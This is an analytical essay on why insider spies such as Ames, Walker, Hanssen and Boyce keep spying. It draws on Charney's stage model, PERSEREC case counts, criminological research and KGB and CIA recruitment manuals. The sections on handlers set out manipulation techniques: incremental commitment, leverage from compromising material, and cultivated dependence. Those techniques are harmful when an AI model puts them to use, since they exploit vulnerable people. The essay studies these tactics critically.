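# Why insiders who begin spying rarely stop

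## What an insider spy is and what follows the first act

An insider spy is a vetted employee or contractor who secretly gives protected information to a foreign intelligence service. Such people are rare, but many have spied for years, and some say afterwards that they never meant to continue. Aldrich Ames, the best-known case, was a counterintelligence officer at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) whose job included regular meetings with Soviet officials. In April 1985, when he was in debt, he approached contacts at the Soviet embassy and sold them some names for $50,000. WETA's *DC's Spy Mailboxes* (2024) recounts his claim that he had planned a one-time deal, but then felt he had "crossed a line" and could never step back. He was still spying when the FBI arrested him in February 1994. According to the US Justice Department's inspector general (USDOJ OIG), his information led to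 the execution of at least ten CIA and FBI sources.

Ames's version deserves some suspicion. He gave it after his arrest, when he had reason to present his spying as one mistake rather than a career he chose, and accounts differ about what he sold that April. According to WETA, he sold the names of double agents he thought nearly worthless to the CIA. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Wilder, 2017), an article in the CIA's own journal, repeats a newspaper report that he named two officers of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, who were secretly working for the FBI. According to the same report, Ames volunteered far more the next month, including what he knew of CIA operations in Moscow, so if he did plan to make only one deal, he kept to that plan for about four weeks.

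Others spied for longer. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, betrayed the Navy's trust for 20 years, according to Herbig's Defense Department research report, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017). Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied on and off from 1979 to 2001. It is puzzling that these men carried on, because every delivery added to the evidence against them and gave more people abroad something to reveal about them.

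### How spying from inside works

An insider starts with access through a desk, a pass and a clearance, which is official permission to see secrets. Wilder reports that 1,220,678 top secret clearances were active in the United States in 2015. Almost none of the people who held them ever looked for someone to buy secrets.

An insider who becomes a spy is either a volunteer, who offers unasked, or a recruit, who responds to an approach from a service, a relative or a friend. In most documented cases the spy approached the service, according to *NOIR* (Irvin, 2016), an article in an Austrian journal of intelligence studies. Hanssen left a letter, signed with a code name, for a Russian officer whose methods he admired. William Kampiles, who had resigned under pressure from a junior CIA post, sold a secret satellite manual to the Soviets in Athens in 1978 for $3,000. Jeffrey Carney, a US Air Force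 linguist in West Berlin, walked through Checkpoint Charlie one night in 1983 intending to defect, but the East Germans persuaded him to return to his post as a spy.

Roy Rhodes, an Army sergeant who worked as a mechanic at the US embassy in Moscow, was recruited to spy. In 1952 he woke after a drinking party beside a Soviet woman. Two weeks later she came back with two men, one of whom she introduced as her brother. Rhodes had a wife and child at home, and he eventually agreed to cooperate. NCISA History (2019) puts his total payment at between $2,500 and $3,000. Walker recruited a friend, his brother and his son, and he tried for years to recruit his daughter. She refused every time, but he still sent her $500, which he called an advance.

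Once the two sides have an arrangement, a foreign intelligence officer called a handler directs, pays and reassures the spy. Intelligence officers call the handler's requests for particular documents or facts "tasking". The spy copies or removes the material at work and passes it on in person or through a dead drop, a hidden place where the two sides exchange documents and money without meeting. With dead drops, a spy can stay anonymous even to his handlers, as Hanssen insisted on doing.

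The psychiatrist David Charney (2010), in *True Psychology of the Insider Spy*, writes that insider spies almost always come to light because someone from the other side, such as a defector or a source still working inside the foreign service, exposes them. Charney gives no count, and some of Wilder's case studies end differently. Walker's ex-wife telephoned the FBI after he stopped her support payments, and Kampiles gave himself away in a letter to a former CIA colleague. Jeffrey Carney's case fits Charney's rule, since his former East German handler tipped off the Americans after the Cold War. If the rule holds even roughly, a spy's safety depends on strangers in a foreign service whom he cannot watch, however careful he is.

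### Charney's ten stages

Charney gives the fullest account of what happens to a spy after the first act. He practises in Alexandria, Virginia, and had treated intelligence employees for about a decade when lawyers for a captured spy, Earl Pitts of the FBI, took him on as a consultant. He later did the same work for Hanssen and for Brian Regan, an Air Force master sergeant. He could visit each man for up to two hours a week over a year, or about a hundred hours each at most. He also studied most of the other American cases in open sources. From these cases he drew a sequence of ten stages, which begins long before the spying and ends in prison.

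Charney's first three stages lead up to the first act of espionage. Early experiences leave a person sensitive to certain blows, troubles pile up at work or at home, and in a crisis he settles on espionage as the way out. Charney traces this to "an intolerable sense of personal failure, as privately defined by that person", though colleagues may see nothing wrong. *The Ten Life Stages of the Insider Spy*, published on his NOIR4USA website, argues from this that people become insider spies through life experience rather than being born that way.

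NOIR4USA's *Life Stages of Insider Spy* describes stage four, which follows recruitment, as a honeymoon of one to several months. The new spy feels relieved, even euphoric. His money worries ease, and his handler seems to like him and recognise his worth. Learning secret techniques and stealing documents is more exciting than his day job. Irvin, who retells the stages, adds that the spy enjoys outwitting the people he blames for his troubles and feels back in control of his life.

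Once the crisis passes, the spy can reflect on what he has done. NOIR4USA's *Life Stages of the Insider Spy* calls this stage five, remorse. He considers telling his handler that it was all a terrible mistake, but gives up the idea because it would be like trying to get out of a deal with the Mafia. He also considers turning himself in, but that would certainly end his career and might put him in jail, and his family, who had no part in it, would suffer too. (Charney later proposed a form of amnesty to change this calculation.) So he keeps spying and hopes for the best. He took up espionage because he could not bear having lost control of his life, but he has failed a second time, and a foreign service now controls much of it.

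Charney says that greed, grievance or ideology may have led different people to espionage, but from this point on the differences stop mattering because they are all stuck. He is not quite consistent about how many insider spies this covers. He first says "most" of them share this condition, then a few lines later says "all" of them do.

Stage six is the active career, which can last a few days or several decades. The original motive may well disappear during this time, as the spy pays off his debts, loses faith in the cause, or outlasts the boss he hated. He continues anyway because getting out is as hard as ever. The exciting second job becomes a routine of tasking, meetings and concealment, with the constant worry that a defector will name him. Irvin suggests that a spy's ability to bear this depends on how well he can keep justifying himself. If this part of the account is right, it explains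 much of why insiders rarely stop, since a person's reasons for starting would then do little to explain why he continues.

Stage seven is dormancy, when the spy passes nothing but has neither confessed nor been arrested. Sometimes he delivers less and less, hoping the handler will lose interest. Sometimes the handler orders him to lie low for safety, or a new posting takes away his access. Irvin thinks these spells are usually temporary. The handler is likely to push the spy towards a job with better access, or to get back in touch when conditions improve. The spy is still at risk while dormant, because a defector can expose old deliveries decades later. The last three stages are the approach of arrest, the arrest itself and the brooding in jail. According to Wilder, both Hanssen and Jeffrey Carney asked the officers who arrested them what had taken so long.

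Three men are a weak basis for a general theory, as Irvin concedes, and the way Charney met them probably influenced what they told him. He was working for the defense and offered Pitts a chance to redeem himself a little by talking openly. A prisoner in that position has good reason to present himself as an ordinary man in a trap. The FBI had caught all three, so none of them would have told Charney that leaving is easier than it looks. A fourth spy, Jeffrey Carney, supports Charney's account. He wrote that reading the stages made him tremble as he recalled his own entry into espionage, although his words appear as a testimonial on Charney's own site.

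Wilder gives personality much more weight. In her model, a person spies only if he has a dysfunctional personality, a crisis and an easy opportunity. She sorts spies by type and doesn't suggest that they all end up in the same state of mind. Some of her material fits poorly with Charney's account. Walker, her example of a psychopath, described his spying as an exciting game that paid well, and joked that his mistake was not killing his ex-wife. Hanssen, one of Charney's own three, complained to his handlers of their silence and told them that giving up on him would be a mistake. Neither man seems to have wanted to stop. Charney and Irvin (2016), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, also report that imprisoned spies in Project Slammer, a US government interview study, showed no remorse until after their arrest, yet had been reluctant to break out of spying because they feared the punishment.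 Charney's claim that spies in stage five are stuck therefore has better support than his claim that they feel remorse.

A spy could be stuck for several reasons, which may not be equally strong. His handlers have leverage over him, chiefly because they can reveal what he has already done, and they can also hold him with praise and attention. Fear of exposure keeps him from confessing because he knows of no safe way to do it. Money keeps him spying once he relies on the next payment. Each new act is also easier than the last because he has already found reasons to excuse the earlier ones.

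### What counts as stopping

Stopping can mean pausing, quitting for good or confessing, and a spy might do one of these without the others. Whether spies rarely stop depends on which meaning is used.

A pause is a dormant period after which the spy resumes spying. By Wilder's count, Hanssen was active for nine of 21 years, so anyone observing him during a long gap would have thought he had quit.

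In a lasting end, the spy never passes anything again but tells nobody what he did. Rhodes broke off contact with the Soviets when he went home to the United States in 1953. The move may have made stopping easier by taking him away from the people who had trapped him. At the time, a lasting end looks exactly like a pause, so if the police arrest a spy during a quiet spell, nobody will ever know which it was.

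A confession counts as stopping here only if the spy makes it to his own side before he is caught. An admission after arrest, such as Jeffrey Carney's, comes too late. Kampiles is a borderline case because, in the letter that exposed him, he described meetings with a Soviet and offered to tell the CIA more but did not directly admit to handing over documents. He had vaguely hoped that the agency would see his talent and use him as a double agent against Moscow. He received a 40-year sentence.

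An insider's involvement with a foreign service can continue after events that seem to end it. Walker lost his access when he retired from the Navy, but his friend and relatives kept supplying him with secrets. Jeffrey Carney deserted in 1985 because he feared a lie-detector test would expose him. He fled to the East Germans, who resettled him in East Berlin and had him transcribe intercepted conversations of American personnel. Jim Nicholson was a CIA officer whom the FBI arrested in 1996 for spying for Russia. While in prison, he got his youngest son to collect more than $47,000 from Russian officials, which he called a pension.

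## How many spies stop, and what the record can show

The fullest public count of American spies comes from PERSEREC, a research center for personnel security that the Defense Department set up in 1986 after John Walker's arrest. Its staff built a database from newspapers, biographies and other open sources. By 2015 the database covered 209 Americans, and Herbig sorted them by how long each had spied. Most gave or tried to give secrets to a foreign government, but some leaked to the press or broke export laws.

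The authorities intercepted 54 of the 209 before they could pass anything. Those 54 never had the chance to stop or carry on, so they have to be left out of the count. Many of them were caught in stings. Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, found at least 16 people since 1976 who telephoned or visited the Soviet embassy to offer secrets. In every case the FBI learned of the offer, bought the material and arrested the seller.

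That leaves 155 people who did pass information. Of these, 38 spied for less than a year, 61 for one to 4.9 years, and 56 for five years or more. About three in four kept going for at least a year.

| Began spying | All offenders | Intercepted | Under 1 year | 1 to 4.9 years | 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 6 | 14 | 23 | 25 (37%) |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 29 | 10 | 16 | 19 (26%) |
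| 1990–2015 | 67 | 19 | 14 | 22 | 12 (18%) |

The percentages are shares of all offenders in each group, including those the authorities intercepted. Herbig calls the fall in long careers from 37% to 18% heartening for counterespionage.

The first half of that fall occurred because a wave of young enlisted men in the 1980s tried to sell secrets and mostly failed, which raised the total number of cases, and not because spies gave up sooner. When intercepted cases are excluded, long careers made up 40% of the earliest group and 42% of the 1980s group.

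The FBI had also become better at catching beginners. According to Taylor and Snow, the authorities caught 23% of the spies detected between 1945 and 1977 on their first attempt, and 38% of those detected from 1978 on. Taylor and Snow give much of the credit to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which let a special court approve electronic surveillance in secret. Attorneys general had approved an average of 177 national security surveillances a year between 1965 and 1974, whereas the new court approved about 530 a year between 1980 and 1994. A tap on an embassy's telephone probably works better against newcomers, who have to make contact, than against spies who already have a handler and a dead drop.

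Even among people who passed something, long careers were rarer in the latest group, at 25%. But this group leans toward short careers because the count stopped in 2015. Someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by then, and someone who began in 2000 and was still undetected is not counted.

PERSEREC's repeated counts of people who began spying in the 1980s show that this effect can be large. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) listed 48 of them. The authorities had intercepted 28, and the other 20 had passed information. Herbig's count 25 years later listed 29 who had been intercepted and 45 who had passed information.

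PERSEREC widened its definition of espionage somewhat in between, but that cannot explain much of the rise, since 95% of Herbig's 1980s group had committed classic espionage. Her list includes 19 people who began in the 1980s and were arrested in 1992 or later. Two of them, Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers, started working for Cuba in 1980 and stayed free until 2009.

Wood and Wiskoff warned in a footnote that recent decades were the most likely to gain newly identified spies, but they expected their main findings to hold unless a large number turned up. They suggested calling the 1980s the decade of the intercepted spy because the authorities had stopped 58% of that decade's known spies at the first attempt. The share is 39% in Herbig's figures.

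*Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) described most American espionage as short-lived, with only a fifth of known cases lasting five years or longer. By 2015 that share had risen to 27%. The people who began after 1990 may look more persistent in another 20 years.

### How the careers ended

A spy who passed secrets for three years may have quit, lost his access or gone to prison. PERSEREC's durations don't distinguish between these endings, and Herbig's list of names gives only the dates when each person began spying and was arrested. The center's coders collected more. Wood and Wiskoff describe database fields for the date when the spying ended and for the next job of people who "stopped committing espionage and were not immediately apprehended". The second field suggests that some people did stop.

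Taylor and Snow give start and end dates for most of the 139 Americans on their list. Comparing their end dates with Herbig's arrest dates shows eight people whose spying ended at least three years before their arrest: David Barnett, Thomas Dolce, Jeffrey Gregory, Joseph Helmich, Subrahmanyam Kota, Robert Lipka, Roderick Ramsay and Jeffrey Rondeau. The gap ranges from about three years for Barnett, who had worked for the CIA, to about 22 for Lipka, who had worked at the National Security Agency.

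These eight long gaps do not prove that all eight spies decided to quit. Neither list gives reasons, and some of the eight may have lost their access or their buyer. The cases are also not all independent, because Gregory, Ramsay and Rondeau belonged to one ring of soldiers in Germany under an Army sergeant, Clyde Conrad.

Some of the dates are also doubtful. Taylor and Snow list William Bell, an engineer at Hughes Aircraft, as spying until June 1983, two years after the arrest date that Herbig gives. They list Roy Rhodes, the Army sergeant recruited in Moscow, as spying until 1958, which is after his arrest and about five years after he seems to have broken off contact. If he did break off contact then, he is a ninth case.

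Spies who lose a job with access to secrets do not always stop spying. Wood and Wiskoff found that 26 of the 117 spies they studied either continued after leaving the job or began only then. Seven of the 117 defected, which ended their work as insiders but does not show that they wanted to stop helping the other side.

Nobody can tell from these lists how many spies stopped by choice, but the lists do show that a few had passed no information for years when they were caught.

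### Why caught spies misrepresent all spies

Even a complete record of how caught spies ended their spying would leave out anyone who stopped and was never caught. Wood and Wiskoff say it is impossible to know how many people spied in the past without detection or are doing so now. Herbig and Wiskoff add that some known cases remain classified, and that the government declined to prosecute others, often to keep information out of open court. Routine screening does little to reveal undetected spies, since at least six Americans went through it and kept their clearances while they were spying.

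The spies missing from the record probably differ from those in it, because each extra year of spying is another chance to be caught. Suppose that spies have a 10% chance of being caught in each year they are active and no chance afterwards. Take 100 spies who quit after one year and 100 who mean to continue for ten. The authorities catch 10 of the one-year spies. Each ten-year spy has a 35% chance of staying free (0.9 to the tenth power), so the authorities catch about 65 of them. Quitters are half of all the spies but only 10 of the 75 prisoners, or 13%, so a psychiatrist who interviewed the prisoners would conclude that spies rarely stop.

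The lengths of those 75 careers would be misleading too. The authorities catch 10 of the would-be ten-year spies in their first year, and in a table of durations these look the same as the 10 quitters. Of the 75 careers, 20 last less than a year, about 31 last between one and five years, and about 24 last longer. These proportions happen to be close to the real ones, but so are the proportions in an imaginary world where nobody quits and the yearly chance of capture is 20%.

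| | Under 1 year | 1 to 5 years | 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 155 spies in Herbig's data who passed information | 25% | 39% | 36% |
| Half of all spies quit after a year; 10% yearly chance of capture | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| Nobody quits; 20% yearly chance of capture | 20% | 47% | 33% |

If two such different imaginary populations can produce roughly the same table of arrests, we cannot use the length of known careers to work out how many spies stop. Neither population is meant as an estimate.

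The example understates the risk to spies who quit, since a defector or an old file can still expose them. A defector who has read the files can name someone who spied for one year as easily as someone who spied for ten. Herbig's list includes James Clark, Kurt Stand and Theresa Squillacote, who had all spied for East Germany and were arrested in October 1997, seven years after that state ceased to exist.

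Later exposure of this kind adds some quitters to the record. If each one-year spy in the example still has a 2% yearly risk of being caught for the nine years after quitting, the authorities catch about 25 of them instead of 10, and quitters make up 28% of those caught. If the risk stayed at 10% a year after quitting, the authorities would catch equal numbers of both kinds of spy, and the record would not have this bias. The true risk after quitting is unknown, but it is probably lower than the risk while active, because a former spy no longer copies documents, visits dead drops or spends unexplained cash.

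People who confess early may also be missing because their cases never became public. PERSEREC includes some people whom the government discharged, allowed to retire or gave immunity, but only if their cases reached open sources. An employee who handed over one document, regretted it and told his own security office might leave no public trace. The gap is probably worst for the 1960s and early 1970s. Wood and Wiskoff suggest that prosecutors were cautious about espionage cases until 1977, when the Carter administration began to pursue them aggressively.

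### Whether the first act changes the person

Taylor and Snow estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to secrets ever commit treason. They base this on about 30 people charged during the 1980s, when some three million Americans held clearances. Yet three in four known spies who passed anything continued for a year or more. Even allowing for the bias in the record, a person who has spied once is far more likely to spy again than a colleague is to start spying.

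Spies may rarely stop because the first act changes them, but the pattern alone doesn't show this. Criminologists face the same problem in explaining why people who have committed ordinary crimes are more likely to offend again. In *Population Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, a review of this research, Nagin and Paternoster (2000) say that at least two processes could produce the pattern.

There are two explanations for why people who offend once are more likely to offend again. One is fixed propensity, which criminologists call population heterogeneity, in which some people were prone to offend from the start and the first offense only reveals it. The other is state dependence, in which the offense itself raises the chance of another. Nagin and Paternoster (1991), in *On the Relationship of Past and Future Participation in Delinquency*, give the example of a first offense that weakens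 a person's inhibitions.

Fixed propensity can produce a large jump without state dependence. In a hypothetical workforce of 100,000, the chance of offending in any given period is fixed at 0.001 for 99% of employees and 0.5 for the other 1%. In the first period, about 99 of the 99,000 ordinary employees and 500 of the 1,000 prone ones offend, for a total of about 599, or 0.6% of the workforce.

In the next period, half of the 500 prone offenders offend again, and almost none of the 99 ordinary offenders do. That makes about 250 of those 599 people, or 42%, who offend a second time. Knowing that somebody has offended once therefore raises the predicted chance of another offense from 0.6% to about 42%, even though the first offense made nobody more likely to offend.

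To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to follow the same people for a third period and use the order of events. In the imaginary workforce, someone who offended in only one of the first two periods has a 36% chance of offending in the third, whichever period it was, because both histories are equally good evidence of being prone. If offending itself changes people and the effect wears off, someone who offended more recently should be more likely to offend again. The comparison works less well if people's propensities change with age or circumstances.

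Nagin and Paternoster's 1991 paper used data of this kind, with three rounds of information on the same people. But no survey measures everything that makes a person prone to crime. Researchers try to account for the unmeasured part with statistical models, and their conclusions can depend heavily on how they do it.

Research of this type has supported both fixed propensity and state dependence. In data that followed people from age 10 to 31, three of the four factors studied (IQ, criminal parents, poor child-rearing and a taste for risk) had a stable association with crime over a long period, which fits fixed propensity. In records of young offenders elsewhere, an early first offense initially seemed to predict more crime later. Once the researchers allowed for unmeasured propensity, late starters were at greater risk. The researchers took this as a sign of state dependence.

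In *Separating state dependence, experience, and heterogeneity in a model of youth crime*, Mancino, Navarro and Rivers add a third possible explanation, returns to experience, meaning that practice makes crime more rewarding. They use data on serious juvenile offenders and psychological tests to capture differences between them. Experience could matter for spies too. Taylor and Snow were amazed at how clumsy many of the spies they studied were, especially those who tried to make a single sale. A spy who gets through the first year may continue partly because he has become good at it.

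Nobody has run a comparable test on spies, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Researchers can rerun an AI system with and without a first misaligned act, but they cannot rerun a person's career that way. There are also too few spies, and they do not answer surveys while active. Comparing the would-be spies whom the FBI intercepted with those who got through would not isolate the effect of completing a first act, because the intercepted ones mostly went to prison and were different people to begin with. In Wood and Wiskoff's data, the intercepted group had a median age of 23, against 31 for the spies who passed information, and 91% of the intercepted group were volunteers.

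The PERSEREC data offer some indirect evidence that differences between people matter. Among the spies who passed information, Wood and Wiskoff count 20 with an ideological motive, of whom 11 (55%) lasted five years or more, and 47 for whom money was a motive, of whom 16 (34%) lasted as long. This seems to conflict with Charney's view that the original motive stops mattering once a spy is stuck. But more than half of the ideological spies began in the late 1940s, long before the surveillance law of 1978, so they may have lasted longer because the FBI was worse at finding them.

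Other findings count against a fixed propensity. Herbig and Wiskoff report that very few people apply for access to secrets with espionage in mind. A quarter of known American spies had been through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they decided to spy. Circumstances evidently affect when a person offends. They could also explain some of the repetition, even if the first act changed nothing. For example, a man who is in debt for two years has a reason to keep spying throughout that time.

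State dependence, in which spying once makes further spying more likely, need not involve a change of character. The handler's leverage, the fear of confessing and the reliance on payments all begin with the first delivery, and any of them could keep someone spying who was no more inclined to it than most people. They are also easier to look for than a weakened conscience, because letters, payments and threats leave evidence.

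## How handlers keep a spy working

Nelson Drummond, a US Navy clerk in London, was heavily in debt when a Soviet intelligence officer who knew about the debts approached him in late 1957. Drummond received £250 for his first job, getting the officer a Navy identification card. In the appeals court's opinion, *United States of America, Appellee, v. Nelson Cornelious Drummond, Appellant*, Kaufman (1965) writes that "once committed" Drummond regularly supplied classified documents from the files of a Navy headquarters. He continued, with one pause, for almost five years.

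The card was a small request compared with a classified file. But once Drummond had taken money for it, he could no longer tell himself or anyone else that he had done a stranger a favor. The next request could be bigger, because he had already broken the rules.

In a secret 1989 training manual on recruiting foreigners who visited the Soviet Union, the KGB told its officers to strengthen a recruitment "above all" with tasks that break the laws or moral standards of the recruit's own country. Such tasks prove that he is ready to work and make it "impossible or difficult" for him to refuse later (*Notes on Political Espionage from USSR Territory*, a partial translation by The Interpreter). A European security service gave the manual to a US news site, and two former American intelligence officers vouched for it, according to The Daily Beast's *Revealed*.

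Some recruits had no secrets to give, but KGB officers found tasks for them anyway, so they would feel they were doing real intelligence work. A foreign student might collect compromising facts about his countrymen. While home on holiday, he might fetch a package that the KGB itself had hidden. The errand gave the KGB no information about his country, but it tested him and drew him further in.

The first act is more useful to the service if there is a record of it. According to the 1989 manual, one advantage of working on Soviet soil is that officers can document what a recruit says and does. They can also watch his mood afterwards and put more pressure on him if he hesitates. A signed receipt for money would also serve as a record. Kaufman mentions no receipt in Drummond's case, but the Soviets had received the card and soon had the documents too.

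### From MICE to RASCLS

CIA officers use the acronym MICE to explain why people spy: money, ideology, compromise (or coercion) and ego (or excitement). Burkett argues in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, an article in the CIA's journal, that this list is too simple. A grievance or a bruised ego may start someone spying, but Burkett doubts that it will keep that person spying for decades. He prefers RASCLS, a list of six ways to influence people drawn from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's work on how salespeople, fundraisers and confidence tricksters get others to agree.

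| Principle | Why it works | What a handler can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocation | People feel they should return a favor | Help with a visa or a small problem, then ask for something back |
| Authority | People defer to those who seem powerful or expert | Suggest that a strong organization stands behind him |
| Scarcity | People want what they may soon lose | Warn that his superiors will end the relationship unless they see results |
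| Commitment and consistency | People like to act in line with what they have already done | Use the first favor to justify the next |
| Liking | People say yes to those who resemble and praise them | Find shared interests and become a confidant |
| Social proof | People copy what others do | Mention others who have done the same thing successfully |

Burkett's example of a first request is an office's internal telephone directory. It isn't public, but handing it over hardly feels like treason. A handler could keep it as evidence for blackmail, but Burkett recommends instead reminding the person that he has already shared information for the good of both countries and inviting him to go on "cooperating".

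The advice on scarcity assumes that the spy wants to continue. Someone who wanted to stop would welcome a warning that headquarters may drop him. The warning works on a person who is afraid of losing the money or the attention, like Robert Hanssen, who complained when his handlers were silent.

Burkett says that decades of experiments support the six principles, but none of those experiments tested them on spies. He gives no figures showing that handlers who follow them keep their spies longer. The principles are also so broad that several could be found in almost any successful case in hindsight. They are more useful as a list of things to look for than as proof of why a spy keeps working.

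### Friendship and protection

Burkett's main example is Aldrich Ames. Victor Cherkashin, who headed KGB counterintelligence at the Soviet embassy in Washington, described in a memoir how he turned Ames's supposed one-time sale into a lasting arrangement. He used reassurance rather than threats, telling Ames that the KGB's one concern was his security and promising, "We'll play by any rules you give us." Then he asked how the KGB could protect Ames without knowing which of its own people might tell the CIA about him. Ames wrote down almost every source the CIA had in the Soviet Union on a notepad and said, "Just make sure these people don't find anything out about me."

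Cherkashin made the most damaging request of Ames's career sound like a safety measure. Ames already feared exposure, so Cherkashin only had to present himself as the person who could prevent it.

As a retired spymaster, Cherkashin has a motive to credit his own charm. His memoir's subtitle calls him the man who recruited Hanssen and Ames, though both had volunteered. His promise to Ames also turned out to be worth little. The KGB rounded up so many of the people Ames had named that the CIA began to hunt for a traitor. In an interview that Wilder quotes, Ames said he was "anxious and amazed and shocked and scared", and that the KGB later told him how acutely it regretted having to act. Ames kept working for the KGB after the arrests, so his trust in that first promise cannot fully explain why he continued.

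Other handlers protected their spies. In the spring of 1958, Drummond's handler warned him that Naval Intelligence was investigating him. He stopped for a while, escaped detection and resumed after the Navy moved him to the United States. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, came under suspicion in 1985, and British officers smuggled him to Finland in the trunk of a car, as The Daily Beast's *Here's How the KGB Knew You'd Be a Traitor* recounts. A spy who believes the service would rescue him like that has a reason to stay on good terms with it, since he may need its help at short notice.

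A spy may also have nobody but his handler to talk to. After interviewing Earl Pitts for 20 hours, Charney called a spy one of the loneliest people in the world and "completely dependent on his handler", as quoted by his organization, NOIR.

Handlers cultivate this dependence. Burkett advises officers to make the person feel that they are among the few, perhaps the only ones, who truly understand him. Burkett believes Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, spied for the CIA partly because his handler, George Kisevalter, reminded him of his older brother. Kisevalter also gave Popov money and helped him look competent at his official job. Another CIA officer, Jerry O'Shea, ran a deeply religious spy in a country that banned religion. Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running* reports that the two men prayed together and that this became an important part of their relationship.

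### Why services prefer not to use force

Burkett writes that people coerced into spying "rarely make ideal agents". They are angry, do just enough to avoid punishment and may turn on their handler. He says CIA instructors discourage coercion.

The KGB reached a conclusion similar to that of the article in the CIA's journal, in manuals it never meant outsiders to see. One from 1969, which The Interpreter's *Notes on Recruitment of Agents’ Networks* (2018) summarizes, allows officers to exploit stolen funds or an extramarital affair. But it tells them to offer the target help out of a bad situation instead of pressing him directly, and warns that a person recruited this way is not reliable.

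The manual gives the example of a diplomat in a capitalist country. A woman working for the KGB won his trust and got the key to his safe. Officers then showed him that his secret papers were gone, and he agreed to cooperate to save his career. The notes after this example include a warning that some targets agree, then back out and report the approach to their own side.

Twenty years later the KGB still worried about this. Its 1989 manual warns that people who agree to spy under pressure inside the Soviet Union may change their minds once they get home. Officers were therefore to get such recruits working from belief or for money ("an ideological-political or material basis") before KGB colleagues abroad took them on.

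These manuals show what the KGB taught, and its officers may have behaved worse. The KGB never gave up using compromising material. *The Practice of Recruiting Americans in the USA and Third Countries*, another KGB textbook, by Bruslov, Skvortsov and colleagues, lists facts that could cost a government employee his job among the grounds for recruiting him, along with sympathy for the Soviet Union, resentment of the US government and money trouble.

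### Would a handler carry out the threat?

A handler could ruin a spy with one anonymous letter, but the threat is credible only if the intelligence service would still have a reason to send the letter after the spy quit.

An intelligence service usually has good reasons not to expose a spy who quits. He may come back to work for it if he stays out of prison. His arrest would also show the other side what he had given away, and he would probably talk. Drummond offered to "spill the beans" after about ten minutes in an FBI car. He urged the officers to hurry to a Manhattan apartment where they could catch his Soviet contacts, and gave them his go-between's telephone number. He later identified the contacts from photographs.

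Punishing a spy by betraying him to the FBI could keep others in line only if they knew why he had been caught, but a spy betrayed by his handler looks just like one named by a defector. If the service let the reason get out, it would scare away volunteers, who account for most documented cases.

A handler's threat to expose an insider becomes more frightening but less believable the longer the insider spies. If a diplomat has not yet passed any secrets, the intelligence service loses only a prospect by revealing his affair, even if its own officers arranged the affair. Once he is a productive source, he faces prison instead of a scandal, but his handler is less likely to expose him because the service would lose the secrets he supplies.

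A spy may not reason this way, because he cannot see the service's calculations and may worry that an angry officer would ignore them. Even a small doubt can keep him spying if he thinks only about the near future. In the invented example used earlier, he has a 10% chance of being caught in each year of spying and a 2% chance in each year after quitting. He may also think the service might expose him as soon as he quits. If he looks only one year ahead, carrying on seems safer once he puts the chance of exposure above about 8%. If he looks five years ahead, carrying on means a 41% risk of capture, so it seems safer only if he puts the chance of exposure above about 35%.

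The handler doesn't need to say anything for this to work, and he has reasons to keep quiet. An open threat would spoil the friendship and make the spy see that his protector is also a danger to him. The spy might even go to his own security office before the handler could act.

### Feeling trapped without being threatened

Christopher Boyce gave one of the best-known descriptions of feeling stuck in spying. In 1975, at 21, he was a clerk at TRW, a CIA contractor in California, with access to secret satellite programs. Over the next 21 months he copied or removed documents, which his childhood friend Andrew Daulton Lee sold to KGB officers in Mexico City.

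Boyce told a Senate subcommittee in April 1985 that whatever a person's reasons for starting to spy, they are lost within a week. He said he had found no thrill in spying, only depression and "a hopeless enslavement to an inhuman, uncaring foreign bureaucracy". He woke up afraid each morning and had to steel himself to go back into the vault where he worked. The journal *Polygraph* printed his statement with that of another witness, Stilwell (1985).

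Yet Boyce described no threat from the KGB. He recalled a KGB officer assuring him that there were ways to beat a lie-detector test, but he didn't believe it. He was so afraid of the test that he resolved never to work for the CIA itself, though he twice had the chance. A source inside the CIA would have been valuable to the KGB, so if its officers wanted him to take the job, they did not have enough power over him to make him do it.

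The Los Angeles Times' *SPY* (1985) reports that Boyce stopped four times during his Senate testimony to fight back tears, and that Senator William Cohen called the statement one of the most powerful the panel had heard. Boyce was then serving 68 years for espionage and for bank robberies he committed after escaping from prison, so he had reason to want sympathy. He gave similar television interviews, which the newspaper covered under the headline *Baloney Salesman*.

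Boyce also told the senators that every American who had gone to the KGB had come to regret it. He could not have known that, and John Walker remembered his own spying as an exciting game. NOIR presents Boyce's testimony as an example of Charney's fifth stage, remorse. It fits that stage well, but it is one man's account, given eight years after his conviction.

Boyce felt enslaved, which is compatible with the evidence that handlers prefer reassurance to threats. He knew what the KGB had received from him, so he could work out its hold over him without being threatened. Friendship with a handler probably explains little in his case, because Lee made the deliveries.

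Drummond, by contrast, went looking for his handlers when he was short of money, at the Soviet embassy in London and later at their United Nations offices in New York. On those occasions, at least, they tried to hold him back and reprimanded him for his recklessness.

### Volunteers and recruits

A recruit usually gets to know the officer before he commits a crime. The 1969 KGB manual describes "Shmidt", an émigré engineer who designed artillery and hated communism. A Soviet contact played on his dislike of German militarism. Shmidt's request for help finding a sister he had lost touch with in the Soviet Union brought them closer, and he eventually handed over a type of ammunition he had designed. Training manuals probably favor successful cases, but this one shows that the KGB hoped to build a relationship before the recruit committed a crime.

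A volunteer commits his crime before a handler asks him for anything. According to The Daily Beast, the first package Ames left at the Soviet embassy included a page from the CIA's internal telephone directory with his own name underlined. A handler might spend months coaxing a recruit to bring him such a directory, but Ames supplied a page unasked. He gave the KGB both his identity and the proof against him that day.

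A volunteer may be a plant, so the 1969 manual tells officers to check anyone who offers his services, even if a trusted source recommends him. It describes a friendly magazine editor, "Hopper", who brought the Soviets a report on a reactionary group and offered to join the group. Moscow's files showed that he had spied against the Soviets for German intelligence since 1933, and headquarters told the officer to break off contact politely. A handler can also test a volunteer by demanding better secrets, which a real spy can supply more easily than a plant can, and a volunteer who supplies them then has more to hide.

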